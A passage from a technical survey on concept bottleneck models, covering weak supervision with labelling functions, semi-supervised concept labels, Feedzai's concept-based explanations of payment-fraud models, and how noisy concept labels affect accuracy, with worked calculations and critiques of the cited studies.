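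*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) provides some more direct evidence for an earlier version of the model. A radiologist rated explanations for 60 x-rays and found those from the concept model more clinically relevant than those from five other methods. The test was small and had only one judge, but it did not depend on the report labels.

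### Combining several imperfect rules

Rules that cover the same concept will sometimes disagree. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) treats each rule as a labelling function, a short program that votes "yes" or "no" on an example, or abstains. A label model then estimates how accurate each function is and combines the votes into a probability that the concept is present.

The simplest label model assumes that the functions make their errors independently. Suppose a rule is right with probability α, whether or not the concept is present. A "yes" from that rule is then α/(1 − α) times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. Independence allows these ratios to be multiplied, which means adding their logarithms:

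log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + v₁·log(α₁/(1 − α₁)) + v₂·log(α₂/(1 − α₂)) + …

Here π is the prior probability of the concept, and each v is 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for no vote.

Suppose three rules with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 vote yes, yes and no. With an even prior, the first term is zero and the log-odds are 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 ≈ 1.83, which is a probability of about 0.86. If the 0.8 rule had voted no and the other two yes, the probability would be about 0.47, so the most accurate rule would narrowly outweigh the other two.

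The probability also depends on the prior. If the concept occurs in only 5% of payments, the original votes give a probability of about 0.25. Many useful concepts are rare, so a prior of 50% would produce far too many positive labels.

There are no true labels to measure the rules' accuracies against. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that three independent rules are enough to calculate them from how often each pair agrees. In the example, the first two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The first and third agree 56% of the time, and the second and third 54%.

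Now define a = 2α − 1 for each rule, so that a coin toss has a = 0 and a perfect rule a = 1. For any two independent rules, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their a values. The three products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, and therefore

a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6,

which gives back the accuracy of 0.8. The square root leaves the sign open, because rules with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree just as often. The method must therefore assume that the rules are better than chance overall. It also measures accuracy against whatever the rules jointly detect, which may not be exactly the concept that an expert has in mind.

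The calculation goes wrong when rules share a cause. Suppose the first two rules both respond to a new delivery address, and the 0.7 rule just repeats the 0.8 rule's vote with some random errors. The 0.7 rule's vote then adds no information. The log-odds should be 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, for a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.86. *Snorkel* calls this problem "double counting".

Shared causes can also ruin the accuracy estimates. *Snorkel* gives an example with ten rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the first five's accuracy at 100% and the other five's at 50%, because it treats perfect agreement as a sign of perfect accuracy.

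*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) detects dependencies between labelling rules by finding pairs whose votes agree more often than their accuracies would explain. The method improved the F1 scores of existing text-extraction systems by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. However, if every rule is applied to the same radiology report, they will all miss a finding that the radiologist left out, and their votes will not reveal the omission.

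The label model's probability can serve as a training target. Ratner and colleagues minimise the expected loss over the possible true labels. With cross-entropy, this means training towards 0.86 instead of 1, so the concept part of the gradient becomes c − 0.86. A network trained this way can also recognise cases that no rule covers. In *Snorkel*, none of the 33 labelling functions voted on a sentence about "weakness after magnesium administration", but the trained network correctly identified it as describing a side effect.

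The same paper reports a test on chest x-rays. Eighteen rules labelled 3,851 reports as normal or abnormal, and an image network trained on their weighted votes reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a simple average of the votes and 0.76 for labels made by hand. Weighting the rules closed about half of the gap between simple averaging and hand labelling. However, these labels were for the decision rather than for concepts. To label concepts this way, someone must write several reasonably independent rules for each one, which becomes laborious with a long list.

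### Spreading a few expert labels

If experts have labelled some examples, a program can use those labels to guess the labels of similar examples. These guesses are called pseudo-labels. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply this idea to a set of images in which every image has a decision label but only a few have concept labels.

One method estimates an image's missing concept labels from its closest matches among the labelled images, using features from an image network to measure similarity. It averages the matches' concept labels, giving closer matches more weight. For example, if most of the matching birds have black wings, the new bird probably does too.

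Images can be similar for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as a common background, so the method makes a second guess by comparing its internal representation of "black wing" with each region of the image. The similarities form a heatmap, and the guess is "yes" if their average exceeds a threshold. An alignment loss penalises disagreement between the two guesses. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss, the decision loss and the concept loss on the expert labels.

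This semi-supervised method builds on the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. The table compares the method, using concept labels for 10% of the images, with a concept embedding model trained on all the labels. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Images | Concepts, 10% labelled | Concepts, all labelled | Decision, 10% labelled | Decision, all labelled |
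|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.9 | 96.4 | 67.7 | 79.8 |
| Animals | 96.5 | 95.9 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Blood cells | 94.0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Skin lesions | 73.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |

Using a tenth of the labels lowers accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points for concepts and 4 for decisions, but decision accuracy on birds falls by 12 points. Concept accuracy on birds also overstates how well the model recognises attributes, because each bird lacks most of the listed attributes and a model can score well by usually answering "absent". Even so, the method needs few labels. With one labelled photograph per species, it predicted 89.0% of bird attributes and 66.7% of species correctly.

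The heatmaps seem to matter more than the neighbours. With 10% of the bird labels, removing the heatmap guesses lowered concept accuracy from 90.9% to 80.6%, while removing the neighbours' labels left it almost unchanged at 91.0%. On skin lesions, though, removing the neighbours' labels lowered concept accuracy from 73.7% to 70.1%.

Good decisions do not show that a model has learned the concepts from so few labels. Hu and colleagues also gave the neighbours' labels to a plain bottleneck and to an ordinary concept embedding model. With 10% of the bird labels, the two models predicted concepts about equally well, at 85.0% and 84.0%. But the plain bottleneck identified the species correctly only 9.8% of the time, against 63.1% for the embedding model. Better concept predictions cannot explain that difference, so the embedding model's vectors probably carried extra information about the species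 to the decision layer.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found a similar pattern on birds. With 10% or 20% of the concept labels, a plain bottleneck kept between 16% and 37% of the decision accuracy it had with all of them, while a concept embedding model kept 86% to 88%. The paper attributes this to the better models assigning evidence to concepts more coherently. Each result comes from a single training run, and the embedding model's extra capacity could explain at least part of the difference.

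### Learning concepts without concept labels

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, designed a network that can train with or without concept labels. An image network feeds two branches. One makes the main prediction, and the other computes a list of concept scores. From these scores, a decoder tries to reconstruct the image and a second classifier tries to reproduce the main prediction. The basic loss is

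L = L_decision + α·L_reconstruction + β·L_fidelity,

where the last term penalises disagreement between the two classifiers. If concept labels exist, training adds a term for matching them. If not, it can add a self-supervised task, for which the program makes its own labels. Here, it rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the rotation from the concept scores.

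On animal photographs, the main classifier was right 81.0% of the time without concept labels, 79.9% with the rotation task and 85.7% with full concept labels. On birds, the figures were 63.1%, 61.9% and 65.3%. The rotation task slightly improved predictions made from the concept scores alone, from 79.3% to 79.8% on animals and from 61.5% to 61.8% on birds, but these gains are too small to show much. The design also has the weakness of parallel heads, because the main prediction bypasses the concepts.

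Identifying rotations does not give concepts names, so Sarkar and colleagues leave people to interpret each one from its highest-scoring images, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, one concept responded to the faces of cheetahs, tigers and other cats. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, each concept matched a single category. An explanation built from such concepts adds little to the decision, because the concepts show only that the image resembles the predicted category.

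Newer methods still have to name the concepts they discover. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of concepts found without labels and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the bottleneck's current errors. This keeps the list short, but people may not be able to name a concept chosen for correcting errors. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to name the discovered concepts and then label which images contain each one. It trains a new bottleneck on those labels. The paper's reason for not attaching names to the original units is that such names are only hypotheses about what the units detect and are often hard to validate.

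## What happened when this was tried on payment fraud?

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers at Feedzai tried several versions of this approach on online retail payments. In the early versions, one network both made and explained each decision. In later versions, the researchers left the fraud model unchanged and trained a second network to explain its decisions.

### Turning fraud rules into concept labels

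JOEL, the chained model that Balayan and colleagues built in 2020, used a dataset of 9.3 million payments, of which about 2% were fraudulent. Every payment already passed through a system of fraud rules. Supervised by fraud specialists, the researchers created about 300 associations between these rules and concepts. For example, the rule "Order contains risky product styles" maps to "suspicious items". A payment that also triggers the rule about trying many cards gets the additional labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

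The rules exist to catch fraud, so few describe normal behaviour. As a result, they covered concepts such as "good customer history" and "all details match" poorly. Only five rules mapped to "suspicious delivery", and they rarely fired.

Balayan and colleagues divided the payments by date. They trained models on the oldest 47%, used the next 16% for validation, and chose the best model using the next 9%. They then tested that model on the newest 28%, which began two months later to imitate the usual delay before a company deploys a model.

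Three of Feedzai's fraud analysts also labelled 1,561 payments by hand. After reviewing each payment, they recorded their decision and marked which concepts on the list they had noticed.

### Chained and parallel heads

The researchers trained 71 chained models and 71 with parallel heads, and compared their fraud recall, the share of frauds each model catches. Recall depends on how readily a model raises an alarm, so they set each model's alarm threshold to give a 3% false positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 3% of legitimate payments. The retailer wanted few false alarms because each one may turn away a genuine customer.

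The best chained model caught 22.81% of frauds and the best parallel model 19.95%. At the fraud rate in the test data, 10,000 payments include about 150 frauds. The chained model would catch 34 of these and the parallel model 30, and each would also flag about 295 legitimate payments.

Both figures are probably a little optimistic, because each is the best of 71 results on the same test data. The overall ranking is more convincing, with chained models in 14 of the top 15 places for fraud recall, though some parallel models predicted the concepts better. In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, parallel heads made more accurate decisions, so the effect of chaining on decision accuracy evidently depends on the data.

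### Agreement with the rules and with the analysts

On the newest payments, with labels made by the rules, the chosen model had a mean concept AUC of 0.8446. On 561 payments that the analysts had labelled, its mean AUC was 0.5393, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random scores. The model was much better at predicting which rules would fire than at predicting what an analyst would find suspicious.

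Balayan and colleagues then trained the model further on the other 1,000 analyst-labelled payments, a step they call human teaching. They raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.05 so that this small set would have a noticeable effect. The mean AUC rose to 0.6125, a relative improvement of 13.57%. The table gives the AUC for each concept.

| Concept | Rule-made labels | Analysts' labels, before teaching | Analysts' labels, after teaching |
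|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
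| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

(The twelve rows for the analysts' labels average 0.53 and 0.60, slightly below the means that Balayan and colleagues report.)

An AUC below 0.5 means that payments with a concept tend to score lower than payments without it. For "suspicious items", the AUC was 0.29, so a payment the analysts had marked with this concept scored lower than an unmarked one 71% of the time. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUC to 0.71, about the same as teaching achieved.

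Small differences from 0.5 mean little in a test of this size. For instance, if the analysts had marked a concept on 30 of the 561 payments, random scores would typically give an AUC within about 0.05 of 0.5. So the 0.48 for "suspicious IP" is no different from guessing, but the 0.29 for "suspicious items" is probably a real reversal.

Teaching made the model worse at predicting four concepts. Its score for "suspicious customer" fell from 0.46 to 0.36, even though it predicted the rule-made version of that label very well. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently from one another, and suggest keeping only labels on which several analysts agree. The analysts were also an imperfect standard, since their accuracy was between 60% and 64% in a small check before they saw any explanations.

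The drop in AUC from 0.84 to 0.54 may overstate the difference between rules and analysts, because the two test sets contain different payments as well as different labels. If the analysts' payments were harder to judge, the AUC would have fallen even if both sets had been labeled the same way. Scoring the model against rule-made labels for the analysts' 561 payments would have separated the two effects, but Balayan and colleagues do not report this.

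Even so, a reversed concept is a serious problem in a chained model. A "suspicious items" score that runs opposite to the analysts' judgement may still help the decision layer detect fraud, but its name would mislead them.

### Combining weak and expert labels

In a 2021 follow-up, Belém and colleagues asked how best to combine many rule-made labels with a few expert ones. They had expert concept labels for roughly 1,300 payments, 842 of which were available for training.

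They measured the decision task by fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more permissive than in the JOEL study, and the concepts by mean average precision. To calculate average precision, one sorts a list by the model's scores, notes the share of correct items so far each time a correct item appears, and averages these shares. If the correct items are in first and third place, the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. Mean average precision averages this result over many lists. Random scores give a mean average precision of roughly the proportion of correct items, but an AUC of about 0.5, so these results are not comparable with JOEL's AUCs.

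The study compared three ways of training:

- **Expert labels only.** The network learns both tasks from the 842 payments and sees no others.
- **Two stages.** The network first learns from about 4.8 million payments with correct fraud labels and weak concept labels. Fine-tuning on expert labels follows, with the hidden layers frozen so that only the concept and decision layers change. Without this precaution, the small second dataset could make the network forget how to detect fraud.
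- **Mixed batches.** The network learns from scratch on batches in which 10% of the payments have expert concept labels and the rest have weak ones.

Belém and colleagues trained many models of each kind, varying the number and size of the layers, the learning rate and the weight on the decision loss. They report most results as ranges.

| Training | Fraud recall at 5% false positives | Mean average precision for concepts |
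|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | about 15% at best | above 50% in only six models |
| First stage, weak labels | mostly above 50% | 20–30% |
| Second stage, with weak and expert labels mixed | 45–80% | 28–40% or 45–60% |
| Mixed batches from scratch | mostly above 54% | better than first stage, worse than second |

With only 842 payments, larger networks and longer training led to overfitting, and the simplest models did best. Pre-training on weak labels greatly improved fraud detection but gave worse concept predictions than the best models trained on expert labels alone. Belém and colleagues attributed the worse concept predictions to errors in the weak labels, which had a low Jaccard similarity to the expert labels. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the rules gave a payment "suspicious items", "suspicious customer" and "suspicious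 payment", and an analyst gave it "suspicious payment" and "suspicious delivery", the similarity would be 1/4.

Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost concept performance while fraud recall stayed about the same. When the fine-tuning batches mixed weak and expert labels, the models fell into two clusters, and those with a larger share of expert labels predicted the concepts better. The model with the best trade-off used only expert labels for fine-tuning. This suggests that weak labels are more useful for training the early layers than for defining the concepts.

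Training from scratch on mixed batches gave consistently reasonable results, but fine-tuned models tended to do better on both tasks. One possible reason is that mixed batches repeat the expert-labelled payments so often that the network could memorise them instead of learning what the concepts have in common. If one pass through the data uses all 4.8 million weakly labelled payments, filling 10% of every batch from the 842 expert-labelled ones means showing each of those more than 600 times.

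### What the headline gains measure

In their abstract, Belém and colleagues report relative improvements of 9.26% on the concept task and 417.8% on the decision task over the baseline trained only on expert labels. For fraud, a 417.8% increase from 15% recall gives about 78%, near the top of the range for fine-tuned models. For concepts, a 9.26% increase would add about five percentage points to a mean average precision of, say, 0.55.

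The gain in fraud detection is poor evidence of what weak concept labels contribute, because the baseline learned to recognise fraud from 842 payments, while the other models had millions of payments with correct fraud labels. Any competent fraud model should improve greatly with so much more data. A fairer baseline would have used all the fraud labels and applied the concept loss only to the 842 payments with expert labels. Comparing that baseline with the two-stage model would show what the weak labels added.

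The concept comparison is cleaner because the baseline and the two-stage models had the same expert concept labels. But the first stage also used the fraud labels, which could have taught the hidden layers useful features even without the weak concept labels. The fairer baseline would also show whether the weak concept labels helped here.

The size of both gains is uncertain. Training used 842 of the expert-labelled payments, which left fewer than 500 for setting thresholds and testing, so a few payments could shift the results noticeably. Belém and colleagues used two random seeds and recommend using more. They also appear to have chosen which pre-trained models to fine-tune based on scores on the expert-labelled test set, which would favour the two-stage method in the final comparison.

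In a patent filing on the method, Belém and colleagues argue that its chained architecture makes the explanations faithful. The 2021 experiments did not test this claim. They measured how well the concepts matched the analysts' labels, but not how decisions responded to changes in concept scores or whether the scores carried other information.

The early Feedzai studies also did not test whether the explanations helped analysts, which Balayan and colleagues left to future work. In user studies by Bogani and colleagues, concept models improved people's decisions only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. These studies also suggest that inaccurate concepts may reduce trust in a model, which would be a concern for a system whose concepts agreed with analysts as poorly as JOEL's did.

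### Explaining a separate fraud model

Making decisions through concepts also reduced accuracy. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) compared fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate on a test set of about a million payments. A concept bottleneck model reached 60.59%, an ordinary neural network 65.55% and LightGBM 68.31%. LightGBM builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, and has no layers in which to place a concept bottleneck.

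ConceptDistil therefore keeps the best fraud model as a "black box" and trains a separate network to imitate its scores. This imitation is known as distillation. One part of the explainer predicts six concepts, and another computes a weight for each from the payment data. The imitated score is

s = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₆c₆,

where c is a concept score and α its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. An analyst sees which concepts are present and how much each contributed to s. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, as in the chained models, but the target for the decision part is now the black box's score instead of the true fraud label.

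Bento and colleagues also changed how they used the rules. They trained random forests, called "concept teachers", on 1,934 payments with expert labels. The inputs were the ordinary payment data, the rules that had fired, and earlier reviewers' decisions. The teachers then labelled about 460,000 payments with a probability for each concept. This method learns from the expert labels how strongly each rule indicates a concept, instead of assuming that the rule implies it.

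On 506 expert-labelled test payments, the teachers had a mean AUC of 75.7%. A network trained on their labels reached 78.1% without seeing the rules or the earlier decisions, far better than JOEL's 54% before teaching and 61% after it. The improvement is hard to attribute to the teachers alone because the payments were different and the list of concepts was shorter. The new list dropped "suspicious customer", "nothing suspicious" and "all details match", three of the four concepts that JOEL still ranked the wrong way after teaching.

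The main measure of the explainer's success is fidelity, which is one minus the average absolute difference between its scores and the black box's. If the black box gives two payments scores of 0.30 and 0.70 and the explainer gives them 0.35 and 0.60, the average difference is 0.075 and the fidelity is 92.5%. The table compares three ways of training the explainer against a baseline network that imitates the black box's scores without predicting concepts. All figures are percentages.

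| Explainer | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.4 | 76.4 | 97.1 | 77.2 |
| Concepts first, then imitation | 88.1 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 78.1 |
| Joint training with a stop-gradient | 87.2 | 76.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 |
| Imitation only | 93.3 | – | 98.4 | – |

Joint training gives the closest imitation, and training the concepts first gives the best concept predictions. The chained models show the same conflict between tasks, but with so few test payments, the small differences in concept AUC are uncertain.

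High fidelity is weaker evidence than it seems, because an explainer can achieve it by always giving the same answer. If all the black box's scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, always answering 0.5 would give a fidelity of at least 90%. Bento and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a constant answer on their data.

Even a close match is weak evidence that ConceptDistil and the model it imitates reach their scores for the same reasons. ConceptDistil computes its weights from the payment data, so it can use information that no concept describes. For example, if the concept scores for a payment range from 0.1 to 0.9, weights can be chosen to give any imitated score in that range.

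The formula also causes a problem for "good customer history". No weight is negative, so with the weights fixed, raising a concept's score cannot lower the imitated fraud score. A good history should lower it, because the analysts found one in 28% of legitimate payments and only 14% of frauds. The explainer can still imitate the black box by giving this concept little weight, but changing the concept's score would move the imitated fraud score in the wrong direction.

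### Adding causes between concepts

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) arranges concepts in a causal graph, where they can count for or against fraud and also influence one another. In one example, the absence of a good customer history raises the scores of several suspicious concepts, which in turn raise the fraud score.

One version of the explainer keeps the strength of each link fixed across payments, while another adjusts it for each payment. On the neural network's scores, fidelity was 96.6% with fixed strengths and 99.3% with adjustable ones, compared with 97.9% for a network that only imitates the black box. For LightGBM, fidelity was about 92% with fixed strengths and 99.4% with adjustable ones. But the part of the explainer that adjusts the strengths receives the black box's score as an input, so it can set them to reproduce that score. Moreira and colleagues attribute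 the higher fidelity to this, so 99% fidelity does not show that the concepts account for the decision.

Fidelity also cannot show whether the causal graph is right. Moreira and colleagues tried graphs from three algorithms that infer causes from data, and one in which no concept influences another. With fixed strengths, fidelity to the neural network was between 96.1% and 96.6% for all four graphs.

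The explainers' concept accuracy was about 82.5%. A model that always answered "absent" would be right about 81.7% of the time, because the analysts marked each of the six concepts as present in 18.3% of payments on average. The AUCs show that the scores contain information about the concepts, but the yes-or-no answers based on them were hardly more accurate than never reporting a concept.

DiConStruct also reports a larger performance loss from using a joint bottleneck. Fraud recall was 47.47% for the bottleneck and 63.35% for the black-box neural network, a gap of 16 points compared with 5 in the ConceptDistil study. This may not be a fair comparison of the two models, because the bottleneck learned from about 460,000 payments that were hard for an existing fraud system to classify, whereas the black box appears to have learned from the full training set of 4.8 million.

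Moreira and colleagues expect the causal graph to reduce leakage but did not measure it. They estimate each concept's effect by intervening on its score, which shows how the explainer works. But LightGBM, the model that rejected the payment, has no "suspicious device" variable to change, so these interventions cannot show whether it would have responded the same way.

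## How do wrong concept labels affect the model?

The effect depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which moves labels away from the intended meaning in a consistent direction. An analyst who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes random errors. A rule that marks every order to a new address as "suspicious delivery" makes systematic errors, because it consistently mislabels orders from customers who have just moved house. With enough data, a network can average out random errors, but it will learn systematic ones.

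### Random errors

Suppose that each label flips with probability g, whatever the payment looks like, and that the concept is truly present in a fraction p of payments like this one. The label will be "yes" if the concept is present and the label did not flip, or if the concept is absent and the label did flip. The probability of a "yes" label is therefore

q = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)g = (1 − 2g)p + g.

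If g is below one half, q rises with p and equals 0.5 exactly when p does. With g = 0.2, for example, p = 0.9 gives q = 0.74 and p = 0.1 gives q = 0.26. A network that learned q perfectly would give the right yes-or-no answer for every payment and rank the payments correctly. Its scores would be too close to 0.5, but anyone who knew g could recover p as (q − g)/(1 − 2g).

At g = 0.5 the labels carry no information. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found this kind of tipping point in practice, where classifiers tolerated random flips up to a certain rate and then failed catastrophically.

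Rare concepts need far more data. If 500 of 10,000 payments (5%) have a concept and g = 0.2, 400 of the 500 keep their "yes" label, but 1,900 of the other 9,500 payments are wrongly labeled "yes". Only 400 of the 2,300 "yes" labels, about 17%, are correct. With g = 0.4, the share is about 7%.

The formula also assumes that "yes" and "no" labels flip equally often. If a rule instead misses 60% of true cases but never raises a false alarm, the probability of a "yes" label is 0.4p, which never exceeds 0.4. A network trained on these labels would always answer "no" at the usual threshold of 0.5. Its ranking would still be correct, and a lower threshold would fix the answers, but choosing that threshold requires some correct labels.

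### Systematic errors

A network trained on the new-address rule learns to predict when the rule fires. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) splits the expected error of such a network into the gap between the true labels and the labeller's labels, and the gap between the labeller's labels and what the network has learned. More data reduces only the second gap. In the paper's experiments, accuracy levelled off earlier for text classifiers trained on a language model's labels than for those trained on human labels.

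The pattern of label errors can matter more than their number. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify linked items, such as 41,551 history books in 12 categories. Accuracy on the books was 83.2% with correct labels. Random errors in 32% of the labels lowered it only to 82.4%, but the same number of errors made by a language model lowered it to 66.5%. The language model's errors were related to the books' content. For example, it put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". Its errors reduced accuracy more than uniformly random ones on nine of the ten datasets. The size of the effect may differ for concepts because these were category labels.

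Systematic errors are also harder to notice than random ones. Random errors in the test labels lower a good model's measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a network that is right 95% of the time would match only 77% of them. But if the same faulty rule produced both the training and test labels, a model that repeats the rule's mistakes will score well. JOEL's concept scores, for example, matched the rules' labels far better than they matched the analysts' labels.

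### Random flips in a concept bottleneck

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured how much randomly flipped labels harm accuracy. They trained bottleneck models with a linear decision layer on two photograph datasets, flipping labels at rates of up to 40%. CUB covers 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

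| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, independent training: species | 74.3 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| Birds, independent training: concepts | 96.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Birds, joint training: species | – | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Birds, joint training: concepts | 92.4 | 85.9 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| Animals, independent training: animal | 86.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 41.9 |
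| Animals, joint training: animal | 88.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Animals, joint training: concepts | 77.8 | 74.2 | 70.1 | 65.4 | 57.4 |

With independent training, species accuracy on birds fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. The concept alignment score, which measures how well the model's internal representations group images by their true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

The amount of data probably explains part of the difference between birds and animals. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, which all share the same concept labels before any are flipped. At a flip rate of 40%, a majority vote over a species' 30 labels for a concept would be wrong about 14% of the time. AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, enough for a majority vote to be almost always right. But independent training still lost half its accuracy on animals at 40%, so a lack of data cannot be the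 whole explanation.

Joint training preserved decision accuracy much better, but its concept predictions were less accurate. At a flip rate of 40%, it still identified half of the birds, but only 57.3% of its concept predictions were correct, not much better than chance. This is probably partly because random flips pull concept scores towards 0.5. The decision loss changes a concept score c in proportion to c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5, so it can more easily make the scores encode the species instead of the concepts. Choosing a method by decision accuracy alone would therefore favour joint training, even though its explanations are less trustworthy.

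Flipping only the concept labels lowered accuracy almost as much as flipping both concept and species labels, while flipping only the species labels had little effect. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simple decision layer, which has too little capacity to memorise wrong species labels. The comparison is also uneven, because at a rate of 30%, flipping the species labels leaves 70% of photographs unchanged, whereas flipping the concept labels gives the average photograph about 34 wrong labels out of 112.

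Wrong labels reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% were. At a flip rate of 40%, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Some concepts will always fall by more than average, so the size of this gap is more informative than the 23%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

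Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous and that flipped labels make rare concepts harder to learn. But an accuracy of 39.6% is worse than guessing, which suggests a bias towards one answer. A model that defaulted to "absent" for uncertain predictions would produce this pattern, because it would miss the few attributes that a bird has.

### Correcting concepts after training on wrong labels

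A person can correct a bottleneck model's concept predictions, but this does not undo what the decision layer learned from wrong labels. Park and colleagues replaced all 112 predicted concepts with their true values. A model trained on correct labels then identified 99.8% of birds. Models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped identified 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. The last figure is below the 74.3% that the model trained on correct labels reached without any corrections.

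When every concept is correct, the remaining errors must come from the decision layer. Independent training normally protects this layer by training it on true concepts, but here the labels used as true concepts contained many errors. At a flip rate of 40%, the decision layer gave little weight to attributes that had been important for identifying Le Conte's sparrow, such as a grey back, and large weights to irrelevant ones.

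People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. The model trained on correct labels tolerated a few wrong corrections, but the models trained on flipped labels lost much more accuracy. One remedy is to treat a correction as evidence rather than as certain, as Park's 2026 latent class model can. When 20% of the users' answers about birds were wrong, it scored 93.7 on a measure of accuracy during correction, while the other models scored at most 84.0.

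### Sharpness-aware training

Park and colleagues' first repair is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It solves

min over w of the max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where w stands for the weights, ε for a small change to them and ρ for the largest change allowed. In each training step, the program computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, and computes the gradient again. It then applies this second gradient to the original weights. For a simple two-layer network, Park and colleagues show that the method acts like a penalty on large weights and activations, which makes it harder to fit individual wrong labels.

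The method's gains are modest. Species accuracy on birds with independent training rose from 50.3% to 54.2% at a flip rate of 20%, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. Accuracy on the susceptible concepts rose by about four points in both cases. But species accuracy also rose without flips, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so for birds the method seems to improve accuracy in general more than it corrects for wrong labels. On animals the gain was 1.3 points without flips and 4.7 points at a flip rate of 40%.

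At a flip rate of 20%, sharpness-aware training also gave higher species accuracy (50.4%) than two standard remedies for wrong labels. Label smoothing, which trains towards softened targets such as 0.9 instead of 1, reached 46.8%. Symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second loss term that limits the effect of wrong labels, reached 48.0%. At a flip rate of 30%, sharpness-aware training and symmetric cross-entropy were about equal.

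### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

The second repair uses a person's time more efficiently. The program ranks an image's concepts by entropy, which is highest for scores near 0.5, and the person corrects the most uncertain ones first. The table shows the percentage of birds identified correctly before and after ten corrections.

| Training and order of correction | 20% flipped: none corrected | 20% flipped: ten corrected | 40% flipped: none corrected | 40% flipped: ten corrected |
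|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random order | 50.3 | 62.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary, most uncertain first | 50.3 | 82.0 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Sharpness-aware, random order | 54.2 | 65.6 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Sharpness-aware, most uncertain first | 54.2 | 85.1 | 5.0 | 12.4 |

At a flip rate of 20%, the order of correction matters far more than the training method. Ten well-chosen corrections take the ordinary model past the 74.3% that a cleanly trained model reaches without corrections. The cleanly trained model reaches 87.0% after ten corrections. At a flip rate of 40%, neither repair comes close to restoring the model.

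This method depends on someone who can supply the true values, and on the model being unsure where it is wrong. Randomly flipped labels tend to make the model unsure because they pull scores towards 0.5, but systematic errors may leave it confident. A network that has learned the new-address rule would score every new address close to 1, so an analyst who checked only the uncertain concepts would miss the mistake.

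### A preference-based concept loss

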